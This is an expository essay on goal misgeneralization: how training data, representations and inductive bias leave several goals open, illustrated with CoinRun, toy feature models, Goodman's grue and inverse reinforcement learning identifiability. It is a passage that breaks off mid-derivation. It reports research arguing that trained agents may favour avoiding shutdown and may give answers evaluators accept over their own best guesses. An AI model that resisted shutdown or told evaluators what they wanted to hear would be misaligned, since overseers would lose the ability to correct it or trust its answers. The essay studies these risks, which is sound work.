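# How a learner's representation and hypothesis class determine which goals its training data leave open

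## What does it mean for several goals to fit the same training data?

Reinforcement learning uses reward to train a program called an agent. The agent acts in some environment, a formula scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to raise the score. The designers write the formula to express what they want done. But training covers only some situations, and in those an agent could often earn the same score by pursuing any of several goals. The difference between these goals would show only in situations that training left out. Systems that learn from example text have the same problem.

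Which goals fit depends on the training data, since each new kind of situation can rule some out, and on the terms in which the learner can express a goal. A learner that registers only positions on a map cannot have a goal about colour. If a learner registers every pixel on a screen, its possible goals include some that no person would think to write down.

### The coin at the end of the level

The usual illustration is CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes the player's task as collecting a single coin at the end of each level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, with only the pixels on the screen as input. The agent started each level on the left and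 had to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach the coin, which was always at the right-hand end next to a wall. Touching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the level, and nothing else was rewarded. The researchers then tested the agent with the coin in a random spot that it could reach. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

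*Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training. It differs from a breakdown, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random, and it can occur even when the reward is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give an example without reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They prompted the language model Gopher with ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer had to ask for their values. When they then gave Gopher 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" Asking the user something before answering was consistent with all ten examples.

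Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved how often the agents reached the coin, and larger shares helped more. They also calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would reach it by accident. Even the agent trained without any randomly placed coins reached the coin somewhat more often than that, so the coin had some effect on its behavior.

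"Go to the end of the level" is a loose description, because the agent might have been heading for the wall or just heading right. To tell which, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to states just short of the wall. Two parts of the same agent had therefore learned different proxies from one training run, and neither proxy was the coin.

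CoinRun is an early experiment on a network that learned one game from scratch, and the researchers chose test levels that would expose the problem. Shah and colleagues concede that many of their own examples have the same limitation. They built those examples to show goal misgeneralization, so they could learn little from them about how often it happens.

### When a goal counts as fitting

Stating the CoinRun result exactly takes a few terms.

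- An *objective*, or goal, is a function that scores states, outcomes or behaviour, and that one can describe an agent as pursuing. The *intended objective* is the one the designers want the learner to acquire (reach the coin). A *proxy* is an unintended objective that agrees with it on the training data and departs from it elsewhere (move right).
- The *hypothesis class* contains all the objectives that the learner is able to express.
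- The *representation*, or feature map, is the function that turns a raw observation into the features over which objectives range.
- The *consistent set* contains those members of the hypothesis class that fit all the training data.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the goals that fit an agent's training as its training-compatible goal set. They divide the states of an environment into $S_{\text{train}}$, which the agent visited in training, and $S_{\text{ood}}$, which it did not. A goal is a list of numbers $\theta$, with one reward for each state. It belongs to the set if, in every state in $S_{\text{train}}$, the action that the trained agent would choose has the highest expected reward according to $\theta$. In their CoinRun example, the set contains goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching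 the end of the level.

The set also contains many other goals. A coin does not move during a level, so no training level leads to a state with the coin elsewhere. A goal's rewards for those states can therefore take any values, and the goal will still fit the training data.

The set is this large because the hypothesis class counts any assignment of numbers to states as a goal. Langosco and colleagues used a far smaller class to check their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on a 20-by-20 grid. The only goals they allowed had the form "reach this square". They then tested whether pursuing one of these goals explained a path better than following an arbitrary fixed rule for moving. Paths that kept heading for the goal's old position were classified as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. For paths that imitated an agent that had memorised one route and was lost anywhere else, the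 probability was 0.0674. Even the judgment that an agent has a wrong goal, rather than no goal, depends on the list of candidate goals.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a stricter relation between two goals. They model the environment as a causal diagram, and a change of conditions, such as a coin in a new place, as an intervention $\sigma$ on that diagram. Training covers a set $\mathcal{S}$ of such conditions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The training environment is *ambiguous* between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde U$ if, for every $\sigma$ in $\mathcal{S}$,

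$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U].$$

Training is ambiguous between two objectives only if they have exactly the same optimal policies in all training conditions. This differs from training-compatibility. For example, if a goal gives zero reward everywhere, all actions tie for best, so the trained agent's action is always among the best and the goal is training-compatible. But every policy is optimal for that goal, including standing still, which is not optimal for getting the coin. CoinRun is therefore not ambiguous between the two goals.

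Ambiguity does harm when the objectives later call for different behavior. Friedl and colleagues say that $\tilde U$ *substantially diverges* from $U$ if, in some condition, all the policies that are optimal for $\tilde U$ perform very badly under $U$. Their Lemma 1 applies to a training strategy that may output any agent whose policies are optimal for $U$ throughout $\mathcal{S}$. If the training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, that strategy may output an agent that goal misgeneralizes.

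The proof constructs an agent that acts optimally for $\tilde U$ in every condition, inside training and outside it. Because $\tilde U$ and $U$ have the same optimal policies within $\mathcal{S}$, the agent is also optimal for $U$ there. It therefore performs perfectly in training, and a strategy that accepts any agent that does so may return this one. In the divergent condition, the agent still acts optimally for $\tilde U$ but does very badly by $U$. Resolving the ambiguity requires a condition outside $\mathcal{S}$ in which the optimal policies differ, so more data from the same conditions doesn't help.

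Friedl and colleagues count a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, training could produce either. So the lemma describes what a good training record fails to exclude, and it would not apply to a training algorithm with a known and reliable lean towards coins. They apply it to question-answering systems, which may learn to give the answers an evaluator would accept instead of their own best guesses. They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Dropping such assumptions adds to the ambiguity. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that when an observer knows neither the agent's goal nor its model of the world, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of the two.

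### Which goals fit, and which one the learner acquires

A proxy can fit the training data without being the goal the agent learns. Predicting that the agent will learn the proxy requires an assumption about the learner. Krakovna and Kramar assume, for simplicity, that training draws a goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set.

They consider an agent in an unfamiliar state that can either shut down or carry on. The shutdown state can give reward only once, whereas some other states can give it each time the agent returns to them. If shutting down is best under some training-compatible goal, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a revisitable state produces a goal that fits the training data just as well and favours carrying on. With $n$ revisitable states to swap with, and an agent that gives enough weight to future rewards, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible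 goals favour avoiding shutdown. To conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, they also need the assumption that its goal is drawn uniformly from this set.

CoinRun is evidence that training, at least for that network, doesn't pick uniformly at random among the reward lists that fit the data. If it did, agents trained from different random starting points would behave very differently once the coin moved, because the training data don't constrain the rewards for those states. Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several random seeds, so something other than the data favoured moving right. *Inductive bias* is the general name for whatever makes a learner settle on one hypothesis that fits the data rather than another.

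In a maze experiment from the same paper, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so position did not predict the reward. Colour and shape predicted it equally well, but when the agent had to choose at test between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases in which the red line blocked the way). Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favour proxies that rest on simpler features than the intended objective or are satisfied more often. Shah and colleagues add chance as a factor, such as the network's random initial settings, and acknowledge that knowing several goals are possible does not predict which one training will produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing the training pipeline is enough to predict behaviour, using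 agents from over 100 pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Goals that almost fit

Real training does not fit the data perfectly, so a goal that the data occasionally contradict can survive. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent collects apples, avoids monsters and can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Training had provided evidence against this goal, since apples gave reward and shields never did, but valuing shields too highly lost the agent very little reward in 25 steps. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, generalized correctly.

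Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show that training can leave a proxy goal open when evidence against it is rare enough. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a constant $C$. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training, with the rest non-distinguishing, and a share $\beta$ of deployment. Theorem 1 assumes that returns run from 0 to 1 and that training accepts any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Under these assumptions, if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may accept a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls short on the true goal there by more than $\beta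 C$.

The arithmetic behind it is short. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha\cdot 1 = \alpha \le \varepsilon .$$

If 1% of levels distinguish the goals and training tolerates a loss of 2%, the proxy passes training. Like Lemma 1, the theorem shows only what is possible, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model inductive bias.

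They put a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze and varied $\alpha$, the share of distinguishing levels in training, from 0.001% to 10%, using a standard method that samples training levels from a fixed distribution. Where the cheese usually lay in one corner, agents kept pursuing the corner until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. The threshold was about the same in a maze with keys and chests. Where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough to teach the agents to follow the cheese. CoinRun's 2% falls in between, though Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share. Because these thresholds differ by a factor of ten, no single percentage of corrective examples is safe to rely on. Some of the difference may come from how much return agents lose with each mistake, and some from how readily the network learns to pursue a corner rather than a dish.

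Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training a policy to minimize its worst-case *regret*, the gap between its return and the best return possible in the same level. Instead of averaging over a fixed mix of levels, an adversary picks the mix on which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy learns to keep its regret low on that mix. Pursuing the proxy then leads to high regret even if distinguishing levels were originally rare, because the adversary can fill the mix with them. Their Theorem 2 guarantees that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for the true goal under any distribution over the same space of levels. The guarantee requires that distinguishing levels be available and that the reward in them be correct. In the corner maze, the approximate methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while the standard method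 failed, but each approximate method also failed below some share. With keys and chests, one version did worse than the standard method because it estimated regret poorly.

### Pixels, features and concepts

A goal can be defined over raw observations, features, or concepts. In CoinRun, the network received pixels, the researchers described its goal as a direction of movement, and the designers had a coin in mind. A goal over *raw observations* scores each screen directly, so two screens that differ by one pixel may receive unrelated scores. A goal over *features* depends on the screen only through a few quantities that the representation computes, such as horizontal position or the amount of yellow in view. A network learns its own features, and people may not have words for them. A *concept* is a feature that groups many different observations under one heading, such as "coin" or "honest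 answer", regardless of lighting or phrasing.

Which goals fit the same training levels depends on how the learner represents them. If it scores screens by their pixels, training leaves undetermined the scores of all screens it could never reach. If horizontal position is the only feature, the learner cannot represent "reach the coin", however many training levels move the coin. If the learner can represent just two goals, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end", both fit every ordinary CoinRun level, but one level with the coin out of place can distinguish them.

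## Why do the terms in which goals are written decide which ambiguities exist?

CoinRun has far too many screens for anyone to list the goals that fit its training levels, but a toy version is small enough to count. An observation in the toy version consists of four bits, each on or off:

- *coin* is on when the agent touches the coin;
- *end* is on when the agent stands at the end of the level;
- *texture 1* and *texture 2* describe the background and have nothing to do with the task.

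There are 16 possible observations. A goal is a set of observations that count as success, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ goals. The intended goal, "coin", is the set of eight observations with the coin bit on. In training, coin and end always agree, so the learner never sees a coin away from the end or the end without a coin. The textures take all four combinations, so it sees eight of the 16 observations, each labeled success or failure.

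If the learner's goals depend on the observation only through a feature map $\varphi$, whose value might be the pair (coin, end), its hypothesis class is

$$H_\varphi = \{\, g \circ \varphi \;:\; g \text{ is any function from feature values to success or failure} \,\}.$$

Write $u^*$ for the intended goal and $S$ for the observations that occur in training. The consistent set is then

$$C_\varphi = \{\, h \in H_\varphi \;:\; h(x) = u^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \,\}.$$

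Training fixes $g$ on every feature value that occurs in $S$ and leaves it free on the others. If $k$ feature values never occur in $S$, then $2^k$ goals fit, one for each way of labeling those values. But if the feature map gives the same value to a success and a failure in $S$, no goal fits, because no function $g$ can match both labels.

| Features | Possible values | Values seen in training | Goals that fit | Does "coin" fit? |
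|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four raw bits | 16 | 8 | 256 | yes |
| coin, end, coin XOR texture 1 | 8 | 4 | 16 | yes |
| coin, end | 4 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| coin, texture 1, texture 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 | yes |
| coin | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| end | 2 | 2 | 1 | no |
| texture 1, texture 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | no |

With the features (coin, end), two combinations are missing from the training data: a coin away from the end, and the end without a coin. The learner may count each as a success or a failure, which gives four possible goals: "coin", "end", "both" (only a coin at the end counts) and "either" (a coin or the end is enough). The same training data leave 256 goals open to a learner that works with the raw bits.

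### Coarser features never add goals

A feature map $\psi$ is *coarser* than $\varphi$ if the value of $\varphi$ always determines the value of $\psi$, that is, if $\psi = c \circ \varphi$ for some function $c$. For example, (coin, end) is coarser than the raw bits, because the four bits determine both coin and end.

Any goal over the coarser features has the form $g \circ \psi = (g \circ c) \circ \varphi$, which is also a goal over the finer ones, so $H_\psi$ lies inside $H_\varphi$. Whether a goal fits the training data doesn't depend on which class it comes from, so every goal in $C_\psi$ is also in $C_\varphi$. Making the features coarser can therefore remove goals from the consistent set but never add any.

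Writing goals in finer terms may or may not add goals that fit the training data. The feature "coin XOR texture 1" is on when exactly one of those two bits is on. A learner that already has the coin bit can work out texture 1 from this feature, so adding the feature to (coin, end) splits each of the four values in two. Four of the resulting eight values appear in training, and the number of goals that fit rises from 4 to 16. Under one of the 12 new goals, a coin at the end is a success, and a coin anywhere else is a success only if texture 1 is on.

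Adding both textures to a representation that contains only the coin, however, adds no ambiguity. Training included all eight combinations of coin and textures, so the data determine the goal's value for each one, and "coin" is the only goal that fits. Extra features add ambiguity only when they let the learner represent combinations that never appeared in training. The end bit does this because it always matched the coin in training.

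The features also determine how much the designers gain from one more observation. Suppose they add a coin away from the end, with both textures off. For a learner with the features (coin, end), this settles what to do with every coin away from the end, whatever the texture. For a learner with raw bits, it settles only that one case and leaves the other three texture combinations open. Narrowing the possibilities to a single goal takes two new observations for the first learner and eight for the second.

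### The intended goal must be constant wherever the features are

A small consistent set is no use if it leaves out the intended goal. That goal belongs to $H_\varphi$ exactly when

$$\varphi(x) = \varphi(x') \quad\text{implies}\quad u^*(x) = u^*(x').$$

If two observations share a feature value, every function of the features gives them the same label, so no such function can express a goal that labels them differently. Conversely, if the intended goal gives the same label to all observations that share a feature value, $g$ can assign that label to the value. The intended goal always fits its own training labels, so it is in the consistent set exactly when it meets this condition.

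The learner with only the end bit fails this condition because it gives the same feature value to an agent at the end with the coin and an agent at the end without it, although only the first has succeeded. The only goal that fits its training data is the wrong one.

In training, nobody could tell the end-only learner from one with only the coin bit, because each has one goal left and labels all eight observations correctly. The learner that registers only textures fails at once because every texture appears with both labels, and the designers would notice. If they add a level with the coin away from the end, the end-only learner's consistent set becomes empty, which at least shows them that a feature is missing.

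If $g$ can be any function, the learner can express the intended goal as long as its features together retain the necessary information. No single feature has to represent the coin. For example, suppose the two features are texture 1 and coin XOR texture 1. Neither bit alone gives any information about success in training, but together they determine the coin bit. All four combinations of these bits appear in training, so "coin" is the only goal that fits.

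The coarsest feature map that satisfies the condition is the intended goal itself, which marks each observation as a success or a failure. Designers who could write down that map would already have solved the problem of specifying the goal.

### Encodings that carry the same information

Let *same* be a feature that is on when coin and end agree. The pairs (coin, end), (coin, same) and (end, same) all carry the same information, because any two of the three bits determine the third.

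Each of these pairs determines the others, so each is coarser than the others in the sense above. The three classes of goals therefore contain one another and are identical, so the same four goals fit under all three encodings. This holds for any invertible re-encoding. As long as $g$ can be any function, a representation affects the consistent set only through which observations it encodes identically.

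This changes if $g$ can only have the form "this feature is on". Over (coin, end), both "coin" and "end" fit the training data. Over (coin, same), only "coin" fits, because *same* is on throughout training, including in every failure. Over (end, same), only "end" fits. The learner has the same information and the same data in each case, but the intended goal, "coin", is one of two candidates in the first, the only candidate in the second, and cannot be expressed in the third.

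| Features | Any function | One feature is on | One or more features are all on | Share of weight on "coin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin, end | 4 goals | coin, end | coin, end, both | 1/3 |
| coin, same | the same 4 goals | coin | coin, both | 2/5 |
| end, same | the same 4 goals | end | end, both | 1/5 |

The fourth column allows goals that require several features to be on at once. Under this looser restriction, the set of consistent goals is also different for each encoding.

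In the last column, the learner has a bias instead of a restriction. All four goals are available, but each feature that a goal depends on halves its weight. Over (coin, end), "coin" and "end" depend on one feature each and get weight 1/2, while "both" and "either" depend on two and get 1/4. "Coin" then has a third of the total weight. Over (end, same), "coin" depends on two features, because it means "end and same are both on, or both off". Its share drops to a fifth, while "end" has two fifths.

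Restricting $g$ also breaks the rule that coarser features never add goals. No goal of the form "this feature is on" fits the data when the features are texture 1 and coin XOR texture 1. The coin bit alone is a coarser representation, but the goal "the coin bit is on" fits the data.

All real learners are restricted or biased in some way. A network has a limited size, and training finds some functions of its inputs sooner than others. Two networks with the same information could therefore learn different goals because they encode it differently.

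### Grue and green

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same dependence in ordinary reasoning from evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) illustrates the puzzle with a gemologist who examines many emeralds before some time $t$ and finds that all are green. This seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green.

Goodman then calls a thing *grue* if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald in the gemologist's notebook is grue as well as green. The notebook therefore supports "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green", but the grue hypothesis predicts that the first emerald examined after $t$ will be blue. We can define endlessly many predicates like this that make incompatible predictions.

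Rudolf Carnap suggested excluding any predicate whose definition refers to a particular time or place, as the definition of "grue" does. Goodman replied that whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words are basic. He used a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before $t$ and grue, or not so examined and bleen". The two languages mirror each other exactly, so no test of grammar or meaning picks out the good predicates.

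The toy example has the same structure. Suppose green and blue are the only colours, and let coin stand for green, end for grue, and *same* for "examined before $t$". Grue matches green for things examined before $t$ and is its opposite for everything else, just as end matches coin when *same* is on and is its opposite when *same* is off. End is the compound predicate when the features are coin and *same*, and coin is when they are end and *same*.

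Emeralds are a harder case than the coin in one respect. Designers can add a level with the coin away from the end, but before $t$ nobody can collect an observation made after $t$. Every training set has a last date, so if a learner can express dates, some goals that fit its data change after that date, however much data it has. Only features that omit the date, or a bias against using it, can keep the learner from adopting those goals.

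### The ugly duckling theorem

Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the grue emerald and his own "ugly duckling" as examples of one kind of relativity that comes from logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both. According to the ugly duckling theorem, any two distinguishable things share the same number of predicates if every possible predicate counts. An ugly duckling and a swan are then as similar as two swans.

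Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* quotes Goodman's short version of the count, which treats every set of things as a property. With $n$ things, a set that contains two particular things may include or omit each of the other $n-2$, so any two things share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties.

The same count applies to goals, because a goal in the toy example is a set of observations. With 16 observations, any two are both successes under $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ goals and both failures under another 16,384. The remaining 32,768 goals give them different labels. If all goals are available and none has priority, knowing one observation's label gives no information about any other's. This is why each observation missing from training is a success under exactly 128 of the 256 goals that fit the training data in raw bits, even if it differs from a training observation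 in only one bit.

A learner can generalize only if its class of goals leaves out some possible goals or weights some more than others. The features (coin, end) allow 16 possible goals, and all of them give the same result for observations that differ only in texture. If the class contains only the goals "coin is on" and "end is on", some pairs of observations are more alike than others. A coin at the end agrees with a coin elsewhere on one of the two goals, and with an empty stretch in the middle of the level on neither.

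### Are some predicates more natural than others?

Few people would accept that a raven resembles a writing desk as much as it resembles a magpie. The main reply to both Goodman and Watanabe is that some predicates are more natural than others and should count for more.

Blumson considers two ways to put this. The first is a *sparse* account, on which many predicates don't correspond to real properties and so aren't counted. Blumson argues that several well-motivated accounts of this kind still lead to absurd conclusions. One of them, from the philosopher David Armstrong, allows conjunctive properties such as "red and square" but not negative or disjunctive ones. Blumson argues that it implies each thing has at most one property, so no two different things resemble each other at all. The second way, which he prefers, is to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important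 they are. For a learner, a sparse account corresponds to a smaller hypothesis class, and Blumson's weights correspond to an inductive bias.

Goodman based the weights on how predicates had been used in the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that "green" beats "grue" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. When two hypotheses have the same record of success, the one with the better-entrenched predicate overrides the other. If neither predicate is better entrenched, Goodman's rule supports neither hypothesis. A randomly initialized network has no history of predictions, so entrenchment gives it no reason to prefer "coin" to "end".

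Quine (1969) appeals to similarity instead. Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones would be if only one of them were green. On his account, a predicate supports prediction if it picks out all and only the members of a kind. But Quine calls the scientific standing of similarity and kinds dubious, and the ugly duckling theorem illustrates the problem. Similarity depends on which features count and by how much, so a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse if stripes get enough weight.

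Richard Swinburne offered a test for breaking the tie, but its result depends on the senses of whoever applies it. Because human eyes respond to colour, a person can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but needs the date to tell whether it is grue. A learner whose sensors delivered *end* and *same* directly could detect "end" from one sensor but would need both to detect "coin".

Norton, in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, argues that Goodman's claim that no account of induction can favour green depends on perfect symmetry between the two languages, and that this dependence defeats the riddle's claim to novelty. He says the symmetry can be had in contrived circumstances. The toy example is contrived in this way because its observations contain only four bits. In CoinRun, the coin is a small object on the screen and the end of the level is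 a place next to a wall. There is no reason to expect a network that processes pixels to detect both equally easily, so the symmetry fails.

Even when a learner favours one goal among those that fit its training data equally well, it may not favour the intended one. The CoinRun agents, for example, preferred moving right to getting the coin. The replies to Goodman give people good grounds for reasoning with "green", but whether a given network weights predicates the same way is an empirical question. Proposals such as natural latents aim for a standard of naturalness that different learners would have reason to share.

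### This cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger?

The choice of terms also affects anyone who infers a goal from behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a mouse that moves through a grid towards some cheese. Researchers have proposed calling such a mouse goal-directed to the extent that the hypothesis that it is pursuing cheese predicts its moves well. But the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any mozzarella, or one brand of mozzarella. It might also want to end its hunger or to stop another animal from eating the cheese.

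Rajcic and Søgaard call this the problem of granularity and state it generally. Suppose a list of propositions, $S = \{p_1, \dots, p_n\}$, describes a goal. (Their $S$ is a description, not the set of training observations.) Adding a proposition gives a narrower goal, $S' = \{p_1, \dots, p_{n+1}\}$, and the problem is how an observer can tell which of the two an agent is pursuing. In the toy example, $S$ could contain only "the agent has the coin", and $S'$ could add "the agent is at the end". The goals are then "coin" and "both", and either one fits the training data.

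Observers can separate $S$ from $S'$ only in a situation where everything in $S$ can be true without the extra proposition. If they swap the cheese for another piece and the mouse runs for it, they can rule out "this cheese". If they offer some other food, they may learn whether hunger explains the behaviour better. Each test varies one proposition and leaves many others unchanged, such as those about the brand or the time of day. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the terms of a goal can be vague, leaving it unclear, for example, whether cream cheese would satisfy the mouse or whether legal ownership of the cheese would count as obtaining it.

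They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system it describes. The argument is strong when an observer has only seen behaviour in a narrow range of situations. But some questions of granularity have a definite answer once the observer knows the agent's features. If a mouse can't tell two brands of mozzarella apart, it can't pursue one and avoid the other. The observer can describe "mozzarella" and "this brand" as different goals, but they are the same goal for the mouse.

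Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining an agent's internals will show which goal it has learned. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They think the classifiers failed because very different weights can implement the same goal. The experiment used the raw weights of very simple networks, so it is weak evidence about whether researchers could identify the features that a larger network computes.

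They also describe a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They consider this mouse to be directed towards cheese still, because the environment partly defines a goal. That description predicts the mouse's behavior as long as everything yellow in the grid is cheese. If someone puts a yellow block in the grid, the mouse will treat it like cheese, because its features give both the same value. So "something yellow" is the better description for predicting what the mouse will do in a new grid.

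### Numbers of goals and their probabilities

Of the 256 goals that fit the raw bits, 255 are unintended. This implies a 255 in 256 chance that a learner acquires an unintended goal only if every goal in the set is equally likely. The result of that assumption depends on how one writes the goals, even when the training data are the same. With equal chances, "coin" has a probability of 1/256 over the raw bits, 1/16 with the extra XOR feature and 1/4 over (coin, end). If the only goals are single features, it has a probability of 1/2 over (coin, end), 1 over (coin, same) and 0 over (end, same).

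The count also doesn't measure how much harm the unintended goals would do. Of the 255, eight differ from "coin" on only one of the eight observations missing from training, while one differs on all of them. A designer might not mind any of those eight goals but would mind the last one very much.

Krakovna and Kramar's bound of $n/(n+1)$ on the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown also depends on representation. If the agent's features gave all $n$ revisitable states the same reward, their argument could swap the shutdown reward with only one other reward, so it would guarantee a share of only $1/2$. Experiments can directly measure which of the goals that fit the data networks tend to learn.

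## What stays undetermined when a goal can be any function of states or observations?

In the four-bit version of CoinRun, the training data label each observation as a success or a failure. The actions of an agent over many steps give less direct evidence about its goal, because an action can be worth taking for itself or for what it leads to. Someone who always turns left at a junction may want something at the end of the left-hand corridor, or may just like turning left.

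*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Researchers in this field study *identifiability*, the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind would single out one objective. They have worked out how much ambiguity remains when the reward can be any function of states and actions. The same limits apply to training, so if two rewards would produce the same behaviour throughout training, a process that checks only behaviour can't distinguish an agent pursuing one from an agent pursuing the other.

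### Why a zero reward fits any behaviour

The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*. It has states, actions, a reward, and a probability $T(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count less.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with formally introducing the problem in 2000. Ng and Russell described which rewards fit an agent that acts optimally, if reward depends only on the state. Their condition is easy to derive. Let $V(s)$ be the total discounted reward that the agent collects from $s$ onwards. The agent gets the reward for being in $s$ whatever it does there, so its usual action $a^*$ is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average:

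$$\sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a^*)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s') \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

If the reward is zero everywhere, $V$ is zero everywhere, so both sides are zero and the condition holds for any behaviour. Any constant reward fits for the same reason.

If the reward can also depend on the action, it can just describe the agent's behavior. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same state is optimal under a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for every other action. This reward contains no information about why the agent takes those actions.

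### One free number for each state

An agent that always takes its best action shows which action is best but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a more revealing kind of agent, which also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. A number $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. This agent takes every action sometimes, and takes better actions more often:

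$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\!\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward, $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards, and $V$ now includes the bonus. A zero reward no longer fits all behavior. If every state offers the same number of actions, an agent with a zero reward would choose each with equal probability, so any consistent preference among actions rules out a zero reward.

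Rearranging the two equations gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

An observer who has watched the agent long enough to know $\pi$ and $T$ exactly, and who also knows $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, still cannot determine $V$. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows that replacing $V$ in the formula with any function $v$ of the state gives a reward for which the observed policy is optimal and $v$ is the true value function.

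To prove this, Cao and colleagues take the reward built from $v$ and let $g(s)$ be the gap between its optimal value function and $v$, divided by $\lambda$. The equations then imply that $e^{g(s)}$ is an average, over the agent's actions, of $e^{\gamma \bar g}$, where $\bar g$ is the average gap in the states that the action leads to. The largest gap is therefore at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it isn't positive. The smallest is at least $\gamma$ times itself, so it isn't negative, and every gap must be zero.

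Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy's probabilities in each state add up to 1, so only $n(k-1)$ of them are independent, which leaves $n$ of the reward's numbers free, one for each state. With 100 states and four actions, perfect knowledge of the agent's behaviour still leaves 100 of the 400 numbers free.

In Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible set, the ambiguity came from states the agent never visited in training. Here the observer has seen every action in every state as often as they like, and the ambiguity comes instead from the trade-off between immediate and later reward.

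A method that returns a single reward must choose values for the free numbers. Cao and colleagues note that a popular family of methods assumes that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This amounts to assuming that $V$ is the same in every state or that the agent doesn't look ahead, and the data don't support that assumption over any other.

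### Moving reward from one step to another

Any two rewards that fit the same policy in this setting are related in a simple way. If one comes from the value function $v$ and the other from $v - \Phi$, they differ by

$$r'(s,a) - r(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is a version of *potential shaping*, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 as a way to give an agent extra guidance without changing what it should do. A designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. The agent gains when it moves to a state with higher potential and pays when it leaves. Along any endless path that starts in $s_0$, the additions cancel out:

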